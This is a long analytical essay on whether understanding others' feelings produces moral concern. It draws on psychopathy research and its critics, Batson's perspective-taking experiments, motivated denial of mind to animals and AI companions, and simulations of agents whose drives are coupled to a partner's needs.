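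Jack Henry Abbott, an American prisoner, wrote in *In the Belly of the Beast* (1981) that he knew many emotions "only through words" and could imagine feeling them but didn't feel them. If this is true, he could do what Smith describes in imagination without having the feelings that are supposed to follow. But Abbott had reasons to describe himself this way. The book presented him as someone whom prison had damaged, and it won him admirers, including the novelist Norman Mailer, who supported his release. About six weeks after leaving prison, Abbott stabbed a waiter to death.

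Confessions are usually more believable than boasts because people don't normally invent things that make them look bad, but this is less reliable for men like these. Richie wanted to shock, and a man who says he is incapable of feeling may want others to blame him less. Even an honest man could be wrong about what he lacks, since he has never been able to compare his feelings with anyone else's. Researchers can use what he says to decide what to test, but they still need to test it.

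Other people's observations are better evidence. Hervey Cleckley described Pete, a 17-year-old whose mother, ill and visibly in pain, asked him to fetch some things from the shops. He refused with an indifference she found extreme. He had nothing obvious to gain by looking callous to her. But many teenagers refuse to run errands, and Cleckley chose his cases because they fitted the pattern he wanted to describe.

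Cleckley also doesn't support the claim that psychopaths understand others well. In a passage quoted in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?* (Larsen, 2020), Cleckley compares the psychopath to a colour-blind person. He writes that the psychopath isn't moved by love, horror or goodness, and also can't see that other people are moved by them. Someone who believes that understanding produces concern could therefore cite Cleckley in support.

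Questionnaires are no less open to deception. In *Theory of mind and mentalizing ability in antisocial personality disorders* (2004), Dolan and Fullam compared psychopathic offenders, other offenders with antisocial personality disorder, and staff from prisons and secure hospitals. The three groups rated their own empathic concern almost identically, at 17.6, 18.0 and 17.9. But when asked how characters in stories about social blunders might have felt, the psychopathic offenders averaged 7.8, the other offenders 7.2 and the staff 9.0. Dolan and Fullam conclude that the offenders were indifferent to the effect of the blunders. The answers are weak evidence for this, because a question about how someone felt tests understanding at least as much as concern.

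### Is psychopathy one condition?

On Dolan and Fullam's stories, the offenders who weren't psychopathic did no better than the psychopathic ones. If the researchers had compared only psychopathic offenders with staff, they might have blamed psychopathy for a difficulty that offenders in general seem to have. Most research on clinical psychopathy uses prisoners or patients in secure hospitals, many of whom have had violent childhoods, head injuries or problems with drugs. People with psychopathic traits who stay out of prison may be quite different. Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza and colleagues, whose work Miller summarises, found that such people committed many minor offences but their traits were only weakly related to violent crime.

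The people who meet the threshold may also have little in common. Only four of the 20 items on the PCL-R are about lack of remorse, shallow feeling, callousness and refusal to accept responsibility. Someone could score 0 on those four and the full 2 points on each of the rest, for a total of 32, which is above the usual threshold of 30. Few people would have that profile, because the traits tend to go together, but meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee that someone lacks concern. Scores also depend on the scorer's judgement. In 2013, Daniel Murrie and colleagues hired forensic experts to score the same case files and told some that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores.

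The philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and the psychologists Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths have argued that the evidence about psychopathy is much weaker than its reputation suggests. In a 2020 review, they found little support for the common beliefs that people with high PCL-R scores are exceptionally dangerous, untreatable and without conscience. Jalava and Griffiths had already warned philosophers against building theories on such inconsistent findings. In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), Larsen goes further and argues that the diagnosis has failed scientifically and that courts and prisons should stop relying on it.

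Their criticism of brain research is especially important because scans can make psychopathy look like a definite physical condition. In 2021, Jalava, Griffiths, Larsen and a colleague compared the original studies of brain structure with the reviews that summarised them. The original researchers had often found no difference between people with high PCL-R scores and others, but reviewers were much less likely to mention those results. A reader who saw only the reviews would think the findings were far more consistent than they were.

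Studies of brain activity have similar problems. Timm Poeppl and colleagues (2019) pooled many scanning experiments and found that psychopathy went with less activity in part of the amygdala, as Blair would expect. Philip Deming and Michael Koenigs (2020) did the same and found more activity in a region that included the amygdala. The results may differ because the two teams selected different studies and tasks. Whatever the reason, an underactive amygdala is not an established feature of psychopathy.

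Defenders of the category can point out that it needn't be one disease with one cause to be useful. Doctors treated high blood pressure long before they understood its many causes, and there is no natural point at which it begins. PCL-R scores also predict reoffending to some extent, although this is partly because the checklist counts past crimes. Defenders can also reject the all-or-nothing picture that makes the findings look disappointing. Larsen himself makes this point in his 2020 article. If psychopaths had no moral emotions at all, they should be unable to make moral judgements, but they clearly can make them. If their moral emotions are only weaker than other people's, we should expect small differences in judgement.

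This reply is reasonable, but a theory that predicts some weakness of unspecified size will fit almost any small difference. To test the theory, researchers would have to say in advance how weak a particular emotion must be to make a particular difference to how someone judges or behaves.

The argument from sociopathy could survive even if the critics are right about the category, because one man who is a clear counterexample is enough, whatever his condition is called. But researchers couldn't then use a diagnosis in place of evidence about him. They would have to test how well he understands particular people and then see whether he will give up anything for them in private. Richie is the only man in these case histories with a first-hand report from a stranger who watched him predict what others would believe. That stranger, Kiehl, saw only a trick with an alarm button.

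## Experiments on what moves ordinary people's concern

People with psychopathy, autism or a brain injury differ from others in several ways at once, and nobody can assign these conditions at random. With ordinary volunteers, researchers can randomly choose who will try to take another person's perspective, then test whether those people care more.

### Batson's experiments

The American psychologist Daniel Batson ran dozens of experiments of this kind. In a typical one, students listened to a broadcast about someone in trouble. He asked some to imagine how that person felt, and others to stay objective and not get caught up in what the person had been through. Sometimes a third group imagined how they themselves would feel in that situation. The students then rated how sympathetic, compassionate and tender they felt, and often got a chance to help.

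Batson mainly wanted to know what people want when they feel concern. His *empathy-altruism hypothesis* is that empathic concern makes people want to help for the other person's sake. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) contrasts this with the view of the French writer La Rochefoucauld, who thought that people hope to gain something for themselves from even the most disinterested love.

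In 1982 Daniel Batson and Miho Toi tested whether people help others only to relieve their own distress. Participants heard about Carol, a student who had broken both legs in a car accident and needed someone to go through lecture notes with her. Some were told to listen objectively, and others to imagine her feelings. Within each group, some learned that Carol would soon be back in their class, and others that she would be studying at home, so they could easily avoid seeing her. People who help only to relieve their own distress should help less if she is at home. The objective listeners did, with 76% offering help if Carol would be in their class and 33% if she would be at home. Among those who had imagined her feelings, the figures were 81% and 71%.

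This is evidence against the simplest version of coupling, in which people help because being near another's distress is unpleasant. It doesn't rule out every selfish motive, since the listeners might have helped to avoid feeling guilty later at home. The psychologist Robert Cialdini later argued that imagining someone's feelings makes people feel at one with that person, so that helping them is partly helping oneself.

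The experiments also seemed to establish that the motive, whatever it was, came from imagining another person's feelings. In repeated studies, people who did this reported more concern than people who stayed objective.

### The missing comparison

Batson's usual comparison is between people told to imagine another person's feelings and people told to stay objective. McCullough (2019), in *Empathy*, points out that such an experiment can't show whether imagining raised concern above its usual level, staying objective lowered it, or both. Similarly, people who drank decaffeinated coffee would be more alert than people who took sleeping pills, even if the coffee had no effect. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers also need a group that gets no instruction.

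*Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020) collects the experiments that allow these comparisons, with 177 results from 85 papers. The table gives the differences in self-reported concern, in standard deviations.

| First group compared with second | Results | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine the other's feelings / stay objective | 107 | 0.68 | 0.61 to 0.76 |
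| Imagine oneself in the situation / stay objective | 17 | 0.56 | 0.37 to 0.75 |
| No instruction / stay objective | 13 | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| Imagine the other's feelings / imagine oneself | 19 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 |
| Imagine the other's feelings / no instruction | 18 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.17 |

About 68% of the time, a random person from the group that imagined the other's feelings would report more concern than a random person from the group told to stay objective. The figure falls to 52% when the comparison is with someone who received no instruction, and chance would be 50%. Most of the effect that researchers had credited to perspective-taking therefore seems to come from telling the other group *not* to do it.

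The 0.68 is probably too high. Of those 107 results, 84% were statistically significant, which is more than experiments of that size should produce, so some non-significant results may have gone unpublished. McAuliffe and colleagues used nine methods of estimation, most of which try to correct for this, and their estimates for that comparison ranged from 0.05 to 0.68. Their estimates varied much less for the two comparisons that matter most here. Imagining produced more concern than no instruction, by 0.03 to 0.10, and no instruction produced more concern than staying objective, by 0.36 to 0.53.

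### Two ways to read the result

These numbers are consistent with the view that understanding produces concern. Perhaps ordinary people imagine a sufferer's feelings without being asked, so that asking them to adds nothing, and their concern drops when they make themselves stop. McAuliffe and colleagues cite a study by Mark Davis and others (2004) that fits this explanation. People who responded naturally to a victim reported much the same thoughts and feelings as people who tried to take her perspective. Participants rarely thought about distractions such as her appearance unless they were trying not to consider how she felt.

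But the objective instruction makes two requests. In the 1997 version that McAuliffe and colleagues quote, Batson asked people not to imagine what the person had been through and to remain "objective and detached". These are separate, since a surgeon can picture how frightened her patient is and stay detached while she operates. If the request for detachment lowered the ratings, the experiments show that people can hold back their feelings, but very little about perspective-taking. Nearly all of the ratings were also self-reports, and someone who has just agreed to be detached may be reluctant to admit feeling tender. Researchers could separate the two requests by asking one group to imagine the person's feelings in detail while keeping calm, and another to ignore those feelings but respond however they liked.

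People who tried to stay objective still reported concern. In a preregistered experiment that McAuliffe and others published in 2018, they averaged 5.07 on a seven-point scale of concern, compared with 5.67 for people given no instructions. Nobody knows exactly how much concern a 5 represents. But if these people felt some concern, they felt it while knowing that the woman was suffering and trying not to imagine anything. Nichols would predict roughly this, since his Concern Mechanism needs only the knowledge that someone is in distress.

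Some studies also find that the instruction to imagine works better on people who are less agreeable or less sympathetic to begin with, though others don't. If the effect is real, it fits Keysers and Gazzola's distinction between the ability to empathize and the propensity to do so. An instruction can make up for a weak propensity, but most people empathize without being told to.

People who try to imagine someone's feelings may also get them wrong. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley ran 25 experiments on whether people judge others' thoughts and feelings more accurately when told to take their perspective. They concluded that people need to learn another's perspective, for instance by asking, rather than imagine it. Batson's listeners may therefore have understood Carol no better than anyone else did, and it remains possible that deeper understanding would have made them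 care more. To test this, researchers would have to give people new and accurate information about how someone feels, which is harder than giving them an instruction.

### Taking a rival's perspective

Carol needed help and was no threat to anyone, but perspective-taking can have quite different effects when the other person wants what you want. In *When perspective taking increases taking*, Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006) had people divide scarce resources within a group. Those who considered the other members' point of view said it would be fair to take less themselves, but then took more.

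The Program on Negotiation's *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking* describes one experiment in which people took good chocolate chips from a shared supply for a cookie-baking contest. Some people wrote down only how much would be fair for them to take. Others first thought about what would be fair for everyone else. The second group said a smaller share would be fair for them, but took more chips than the first group.

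The researchers argue that people who think about their rivals expect them to be greedy, and then take more to protect themselves. The effect was weaker when people were cooperating. A related chapter, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups* (Caruso, Epley and Bazerman, 2006), suggests that taking others' perspectives can bring cynical theories about them to mind. The participants were ordinary people who could see what was fair and didn't act on it, which is roughly what the title of Cima's paper says about psychopaths. But the participants seem to have acted more from mistrust than from indifference.

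Jason Pierce and colleagues, in *From Glue to Gasoline* (2013), found something similar for dishonesty. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Dark Side of Empathy*, they asked 70 business students to remember someone they had competed or cooperated with, and then to imagine negotiating with that person. Half considered how they would approach the negotiation, and half imagined the other person's tactics. Imagining the other person's tactics made students more willing to use unethical tactics themselves, but only among those who had remembered a competitor.

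In a second experiment, the researchers gave 233 students four anagrams, two of which had no solution, and asked how many each student had solved. Anyone who claimed more than two was lying. Students who had imagined a competitor's tactics were more likely to lie than those who had imagined a cooperative partner's.

Pierce and colleagues conclude that perspective-taking amplifies whatever relationship people already have, making partners kinder and rivals nastier. The first experiment supports only the claim about rivals, since imagining a cooperative partner's tactics left students about as willing to behave unethically as before. The students were also asked to imagine tactics, and thinking for a few minutes about how a rival might cheat them is likely to make people suspicious. They might react quite differently after thinking about how much the rival is dreading the meeting. Suspicion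 of a competitor also doesn't explain very well why someone would lie to a researcher about anagrams.

Taking an opponent's point of view doesn't always make people behave worse. In *Imagine-Self Perspective-Taking and Rational Self-Interested Behavior*, Karbowski and Ramsza (2017) gave students a game with imaginary money. The first player could gamble on winning €600, but would lose €300 if the second player made a foolish choice. Only 37% took the gamble. Among students who first had to say what they would do in the second player's place, 59% took it. The researchers call this more self-interested, but the gamble cost the second player nothing. The students had noticed that the other player had no good reason to be foolish. *Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation* studied bargaining over who would join a coalition. People who followed an instruction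 to take others' perspectives offered them more generous terms, though they may have done so to get into the coalition.

How people use another person's perspective therefore depends on what they find there, such as a victim's pain or a rival's plans, and on their relationship to that person. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that understanding alone produces concern. It fits the needs view better, because partners need each other and rivals don't, but these experiments measured how much people took and how honest they were, not whether they cared more about a partner.

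### Valuing someone first

Batson came to think that perspective-taking only partly explains empathic emotion. An entry in Grantome, a database of research grants, describes his research and sets out a model in which empathic emotion has two immediate causes: seeing that someone is in need and valuing that person's welfare.

Batson, Eklund and colleagues (2007), in *An additional antecedent of empathic concern*, ran two experiments to test whether valuing someone's welfare is a second cause of empathic concern, besides taking their perspective. In the first, they varied both, and each independently raised concern for a person in need. People who felt more concern also helped more. In the second, they varied only how much people valued the person's welfare. Those who valued her more took her perspective more without being asked, which partly explained their greater concern.

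In these experiments, perspective-taking contributed somewhat to concern, but it was also partly a result of caring. This supports the suspicion that psychopathic prisoners ignore other people's perspectives because they don't care about those people, rather than the other way round.

Valuing someone's welfare for her own sake is very close to what moral concern means, but it can still help explain concern, because the valuing is a lasting attitude and the concern it explains is a feeling. A father values his daughter's welfare even while he is asleep or doing his taxes, and he feels concern when he hears that she has been hurt. Batson's experiments suggest that the attitude comes first and that perspective-taking helps turn it into a feeling on a particular occasion.

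According to the needs view, people come to value those they depend on or feel close to. *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making* (2025) reviews evidence that sharing another's pain often leads people to help, but how much of it they share varies with group membership and intimacy. On the other hand, McAuliffe and colleagues found that most people readily reported concern for a stranger they had only read about or heard on a recording. People may value a stranger's welfare to some extent by default, and stop only if he turns out to be a rival or cruel.

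### Seeing less mind in dinner

Need can also affect concern indirectly, by changing how much people think another creature can feel. According to the mind-perception theory of Gray and his colleagues, people have to see a mind that can suffer before they see a wrong. If what people want affects whether they see such a mind, this theory is harder to distinguish from one that starts from needs.

In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues asked Australian students to rate 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies, on ten mental capacities such as pain, fear, memory and planning. The more mind the students saw in an animal, the less willing they were to eat it (r = −0.42), the worse they thought they would feel about eating it (0.77) and the more wrong they thought eating it would be (0.80). These correlations could simply mean that people avoid eating clever animals.

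The second study tested whether eating animals affects the ratings of their minds. Sixty-six meat-eating students saw a cow and a sheep, each standing in grass. They read that one would move to other paddocks and go on grazing, and that the other would go to an abattoir and end up in supermarkets. On a seven-point scale, they rated the minds of the grazing animals at 4.30 and those of the animals going to the abattoir at 4.08. In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated both studies with 959 American meat eaters and got similar results. For the second study, the standardised difference was 0.30, compared with 0.40 in the original.

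However, both versions always presented the grazing animal first and the animal for slaughter second, so people may have given lower ratings the second time just because they were bored or were using the scale differently. A replication with 959 people can't correct this if it keeps the same order. The difference is also tiny, and it is an average over 15 capacities that include pride and planning, so a student could have rated the sheep lower on planning without doubting that it feels pain.

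The third study is more persuasive on this point because it varied what people expected to eat. Bastian and colleagues report that people who expected to eat meat soon were more inclined to deny that animals have minds, and that doing so made them feel less bad. Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat that study.

If the finding holds, it raises difficulties for both views. It suggests that, contrary to the understanding view, people's sense of how much others can suffer isn't an independent source of concern. It also means that needing a creature as a means can *reduce* concern for it. But it also suggests that people already cared about animals, because somebody who didn't care whether sheep suffer would have no reason to play down their suffering before eating them.

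### Seeing more mind in company

Loneliness seems to have the opposite effect. In 2008, Nicholas Epley and colleagues reported that lonely people saw more human qualities in gadgets, pets and supernatural beings. *An examination of dispositional social needs, agent knowledge, and two dimensions* explains that this research builds on the idea that people who can't get enough human contact look for it elsewhere. It also links the tendency to an anxious style of attachment. *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* notes that the effect also appeared in people whom researchers had made to feel lonely for an experiment, so it doesn't depend only on what lonely people are generally like.

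The effect is not always large. In *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies*, adults' loneliness correlated at 0.22 with their current tendency to treat things as if they were human, accounting for about 5% of the variation between people. When the score also included what they remembered doing as children, the correlation was only 0.08 and could easily have been due to chance.

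In Epley's experiments, lonely people tended to describe their pets as thoughtful, considerate and sympathetic. These qualities would make a dog good company, but they don't imply that it can be badly hurt. A lonely man may believe that his dog understands him and still leave it in a hot car. So these studies are good evidence that affiliative need leads people to see minds, but weaker evidence that it leads them to care about those minds.

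### Robots, chatbots and AI companions

In 2015, vandals in Philadelphia destroyed hitchBOT, a robot that had hitchhiked across Canada. *Empathy for and From Embodied Robots* begins with this case and the shock it caused. The robot had a body made from a bucket and pool noodles for arms, and presumably few people believed it was in pain. They may have felt sorry for it anyway, or they may have been upset as they would be about a smashed statue, because of what the act showed about the vandals. Only the first reaction would be concern for the robot, and even that might disappear if people thought about it.

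Chatbots are a more serious case, since they talk about feelings and some people believe they have them. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, by Jacy Anthis, Janet Pauketat and colleagues (2025), reports that one in five American adults in 2023 thought some AI systems were already sentient, and that 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. The second figure suggests that many people think the capacity to feel is a reason to protect something. But it is easy to support rights for a machine that may never exist, and chatbots have changed a great deal since the survey.

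In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) tested more directly what makes people care. They showed 1,163 people descriptions of AI systems that varied in 11 features and asked how wrong it would be to harm each one. All 11 features made harm seem more wrong. The features with the largest effects were a human-like body and signs of goodwill, such as expressing and recognising emotions, cooperating and making moral judgements. Expressing emotion might be a sign that a system can feel, but a human-like body is not, since mannequins have one too. Cooperativeness matters mainly to people who have to deal with the system.

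The participants had never interacted with the systems they were judging, so the study did not test attachment. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) came closer to doing so. They randomly assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. In the chatbot group, people with a stronger desire for social connection tended to see more human qualities in the chatbot. This resembles Epley's finding about gadgets and pets and has the same limitation, because people can see human qualities in a chatbot without caring what happens to it.

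When the company behind Replika, an AI companion app, removed erotic role play in 2023, many users felt that their companion had become somebody else. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* that these users mourned the old companion. They also found that users of such apps reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

Mourning is ambiguous, however, because a widower grieves both for what he has lost and for what his wife has lost. Replika's users had lost something, but it is unclear how many of them thought their companion had too. Researchers could adapt the judgement of Solomon and ask users whether they would give up their companion for good if that were better for it, for example because its conversations would otherwise distress it. Users who wanted only its company would have no reason to agree.

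Another test is possible with chatbots but not with dogs or wives, because one model may run a very large number of companions at the same time. If a user is concerned about his companion because he thinks it can feel, he should have much the same concern for a stranger's companion that runs on the same model, since whatever enables one to feel is presumably present in the other. If his concern comes from attachment, he will try to save his own companion but care little when the company deletes the others.

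Surveys that find a correlation between seeing feelings in a chatbot and caring about it can't show whether seeing feelings causes the concern. People who are attached to a companion have a motive to see feelings in it, and Batson's second experiment suggests that valuing someone also makes people think more about how things are for that person. A better test would vary attachment and perceived feeling separately. Researchers could give some people a month with a companion chatbot and others a month with the same chatbot as an office assistant, then show half of each group convincing evidence that it can feel and the other half convincing evidence that it can't. (They would have to correct the deception afterwards.) Everyone could then choose, anonymously, how much of their own money to pay to spare the chatbot something it described as unpleasant. If concern depends on perceived feeling,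 the amount people pay should depend mostly on which evidence they saw. If it depends on attachment, people who had a companion should pay even after seeing evidence that it can't feel.

### Whether concern is evidence of moral status

A being has moral status if its welfare matters morally for its own sake. The hitchBOT case is a reason to be cautious about treating people's concern as a sign of moral status, because many people cared a lot about a robot that had no feelings.

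Concern for something is good evidence that it can suffer only when the concern depends on a feature that goes with the ability to suffer. A dog's yelp is fairly good evidence of pain because dogs have nervous systems like ours and normally yelp when something injures them. A chatbot's "that hurts" is much weaker evidence, because the system learned to write from people, who often write about pain, and it would produce such sentences whether or not anything hurt. The company that runs it can also train it to talk about its feelings, which may keep lonely customers subscribed, or to deny that it has any. Users' concern may rise or fall with these decisions even if what the system can feel, if anything, stays the same.

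The objection that outsiders are in no position to judge a companion has some force with animals, since a woman who loves her horse will often notice that it is lame before anyone else does. But a vet can examine the horse and find out whether she was right. A user who has talked to a chatbot for a year has seen many more sentences than a newcomer, though they are the same kind of evidence.

People's indifference to something is no better evidence about whether it has a mind than their concern is. If people who are about to eat beef see less mind in cattle, people who rely on AI systems to answer their customers have a similar motive to see none in those systems. That motive doesn't show that the systems feel, just as a user's loneliness doesn't show that his AI companion feels nothing. A lonely man may be right that his dog is sad, but to find out he would have to observe the dog, and perhaps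 ask someone who doesn't need it for anything.

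## Simulated agents that observe or share another's need

Understanding others, sharing their feelings and needing them are hard to separate in people, but programmers can separate them in simulated agents. They can give one agent exact knowledge of another's need without any motive to relieve it, or make that need count as the first agent's own without giving it that knowledge.

### How a homeostatic agent works

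Living bodies keep things like temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a rule for learning. The agent has an internal variable, such as energy, and a *set point*, the ideal level of that variable. The distance between the two is the agent's *drive*, and the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive. If the agent is 4 units short of energy and a meal supplies 3, the reward is 3. An agent that is already full gets a penalty for the same meal, because it overshoots the set point. Keramati and Gutkin proved that if agents give less weight to later rewards, the behaviour that earns the most reward also best keeps them near the set point.

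In an invented example, agent A has a hunger deficit of 0 and agent B has a deficit of 4. If A shares its food, its own deficit rises to 1 and B's falls to 1. If A's reward depends only on its own deficit, sharing lowers that reward by 1, whether or not A can see exactly how hungry B is.

Now suppose the programmer couples A to B, by adding B's deficit to A's after multiplying it by a weight, w. The total that A works to reduce, its "felt" deficit, is 4w if it keeps the food and 1 + w if it shares. Sharing pays when

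1 + w < 4w, or w > 1/3.

With a weight of 0.5, sharing reduces the felt deficit from 2 to 1.5, so A shares the food. With a weight of 0.3, sharing would raise it from 1.2 to 1.3, so A keeps the food. A small difference in weight can therefore reverse a choice. If people work at all like this, someone whose response to others' distress is somewhat weaker than average might withhold help that most people would give. Over many choices with different costs, the difference in behavior would look more gradual.

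### Three environments for sharing food

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) bases its simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. A "Possessor" has food, and at each step it can eat or pass food to a "Partner", which can't do anything. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to Low at each step, and Low energy stays Low until the agent gets food. The run ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

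The researchers compared four kinds of Possessor, all of which learned by trial and error. The first could observe only its own energy level, and the second could also observe the Partner's. The third couldn't observe the Partner's energy level, but its drive included the Partner's drive with a weight of 0.5. The fourth could observe the Partner's energy level and had the same combined drive as the third.

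Possessors without coupling rarely passed food, whether or not they could see that the Partner was Low, and their runs stayed short. Both kinds of coupled Possessor learned to keep both agents going. This follows from the design, in which being Low is about 2.9 units worse than being High. A Possessor that passes food while it is High takes a 10% risk of dropping to Low, an average loss of about 0.29 units. If the Partner is Low, the food relieves it by 2.9 units, and a coupled Possessor gets half of that, or about 1.5, while an uncoupled one gets nothing.

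Coupled Possessors that couldn't see the Partner's energy passed food often, and so supplied more than the Partner needed. Those that could see it were more likely to pass food when the Partner was Low. Seeing the Partner's energy therefore improved the help but didn't motivate it. Nichols gives perspective-taking the same role in people.

Yoshida and Man again found that only coupled agents learned to help when they tested two harder environments. In the first, the Possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five positions and carry it to a Partner at the other end. In the second, both agents moved around a field where either could collect food, eat it or pass it on. An agent that ran very low on energy or had an accident couldn't move until the other fed it.

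The field also tests instrumental need on a small scale, since either agent might later need the other to rescue it. That possibility didn't lead uncoupled agents to help. But each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and a reward 100 steps away counted for only about 37% as much as an immediate one. An agent would also have had to learn that feeding its partner now made a later rescue more likely. Uncoupled agents might have helped if they had depended on each other more strongly and more often.

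### Reading the partner's expression

The agents in these experiments received the Partner's energy level directly from the computer, which no animal can do. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) therefore added agents that had to infer it from outward signs. Each agent displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its internal state. The same rule turned states into expressions for both agents, but the Possessor had no access to it. The Possessor could observe its own states and expressions, so it trained a decoder on them to infer states from expressions, then applied the decoder to the Partner's expressions.

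This resembles the theory that people interpret others' feelings through their own, and it has the same weakness of relying on the two agents being alike. A Possessor would misread a Partner that showed hunger differently.

The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived in the row of five positions, with 95% confidence intervals from 20 runs.

| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
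|---|---|---|
| Observes the expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Observes the decoded state | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupled to the decoded state | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupled, and observes the expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupled, and observes the decoded state | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A Partner that starts at its set point and never eats runs out of energy after about 333 steps. Possessors that only observed their Partners therefore kept them alive about as long as doing nothing would have.

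Untrained decoders gave inaccurate readings, but to the researchers' surprise, coupled Possessors that used them still kept their Partners alive much longer than Possessors that only observed. Perhaps a wrong reading is still useful if it changes when the Partner's state changes. The estimates are very imprecise, though, and the effect didn't appear in the simpler food-sharing environment. If the effect is real, a coupled agent can help somewhat even when it understands the other's state poorly, much as a toddler offers a sad adult a doll.

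### Cutting the connection

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the comparison with an agent simple enough for a reader to trace each decision. The paper is a preprint by one independent engineer, although the tentative programme of the artificial life conference ALIFE 2026 listed it as a full paper. The agent doesn't learn, and Sanyal wrote its rules by hand. It chooses actions by predicting its own future internal state and scoring the result. With coupling, the partner's energy shortfall adds to the agent's own.

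In the one-step task, the agent has one item of food and can eat it, pass it or do nothing. In the rescue task, it has to fetch food from the left end of a corridor, carry it past a hazard and pass it to a partner at the right end within 18 steps. Agents that only observed the partner's energy ate the food, exactly as agents without that information did. Coupled agents passed it on, even though this left them somewhat worse off.

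| Task | Agent | Its own final energy | Partner's final energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | uncoupled | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| One step | coupled | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Rescue | uncoupled | 0.745 | 0.02 |
| Rescue | coupled | 0.605 | 0.27 |

In the one-step task, the agent switched from eating the food to passing it at a weight of about 0.91. The threshold in the invented example was far lower, at one third, because the food helped B three times as much as giving it up hurt A. In Sanyal's task the food was worth about the same to both, so the partner's shortfall had to count for almost as much as the agent's own.

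Sanyal then damaged the coupled agents by either turning the coupling off or feeding it an incorrect figure for the partner's energy. Each "lesion" ended all helping in both tasks, while a sham lesion changed nothing. The lesions affected only the coupling and left the agent's planning and possible actions unchanged. Sanyal ran each condition 64 times with identical results, but the tasks involve no chance, so the 64 runs amount to one result.

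Coupling didn't always lead to a rescue. When the agents used up little energy, coupled agents helped at every weight from 0.25 to 1. When they used more energy, they didn't help at any weight Sanyal tried. An observer couldn't have told those coupled agents from uncoupled ones by behaviour alone.

### A fixed weight and a changing stake

The threshold is one third, as in the stake model, with the weight w in place of the stake s. But s depends on the helper's situation and falls to zero when the other can no longer contribute. The weight w is part of how the agent works and stays at 0.5 until someone changes it.

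In the food-sharing environment, the Partner never gives anything back and the Possessor does not need the Partner, yet a coupled Possessor feeds it. Such an agent would keep feeding the hunter who lost the use of his legs, but it would also keep feeding a partner that took advantage of it.

A programmer could instead make the weight rise when B had something to offer and fall when B was easy to replace. The agent would then resemble the students with high psychopathy scores who offered much less to a stranger who couldn't refuse than to a friend. For people, proponents of the needs view have to explain how something like a fixed weight could develop when how much we need one another keeps changing. One possible explanation is that it evolved. To test this, researchers could start with uncoupled agents, allow small random changes in w from one generation to the next, and see whether w rises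 in worlds where agents often need one another. Yoshida and Man and Sanyal chose the weight themselves, so their simulations show the effects of coupling but not how it arises.

### Is the result built in?

The failure of uncoupled agents to help is to some extent predictable. Yoshida and Man show that an uncoupled Possessor in the food-sharing environment always does best by eating, and Sanyal points out that with a weight of zero, nothing his agent observes about its partner can affect its score. An agent will ignore information that has no bearing on its reward, which fits Hume's point that belief doesn't motivate action without desire. It was less predictable that agents could learn to fetch and carry food for a partner, and that coupled agents could learn to read the partner's need from its expression.

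A defender of the understanding view might add that receiving a number for someone's energy isn't taking her perspective. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes an agent that comes closer. A simulated robot shares a room with a cat, and either can harm the other in a collision. The robot imagines swapping places with the cat, then uses what it has learned about its own prospects to estimate how good the cat's situation is. This is roughly what Smith describes, except that the robot imagines itself in the cat's place rather than imagining being the cat.

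But the robot also has a "selfishness" setting that determines how much the estimate counts. At 1, the estimate has no effect and the robot behaves like an ordinary learning agent. At lower settings, it harms the cat less often. An injured cat leaves the room and is no longer a danger, so a robot that harms the cat less often takes longer to learn to survive. Bussmann and colleagues treat understanding another's situation and acting on that understanding as separate problems, and they needed a separate part of the program for each.

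Another difficulty is that coupling and concern look the same in these experiments. In Yoshida and Man's equations, the Partner's hunger doesn't use up any of the Possessor's energy but only adds to the total that the Possessor's reward depends on. The reward for passing food is therefore the change in the Possessor's own drive plus half the relief to the Partner. The same equation could describe an agent that suffers from the Partner's hunger or one that values the Partner's welfare half as much as its own. Sanyal says that his coupling differs from a bonus for helping because the partner's distress changes the agent's internal state before it plans. The mechanisms do differ, but a large enough bonus would produce the same choices in his tasks.

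An agent could help without having any needs. Agent C, with no energy level or set point, could be programmed so that its reward is the fall in B's deficit. C would then give B the food and get a reward of 3. The simulations therefore show that an agent helps only if the other's state affects what it is working towards, not that concern requires need.

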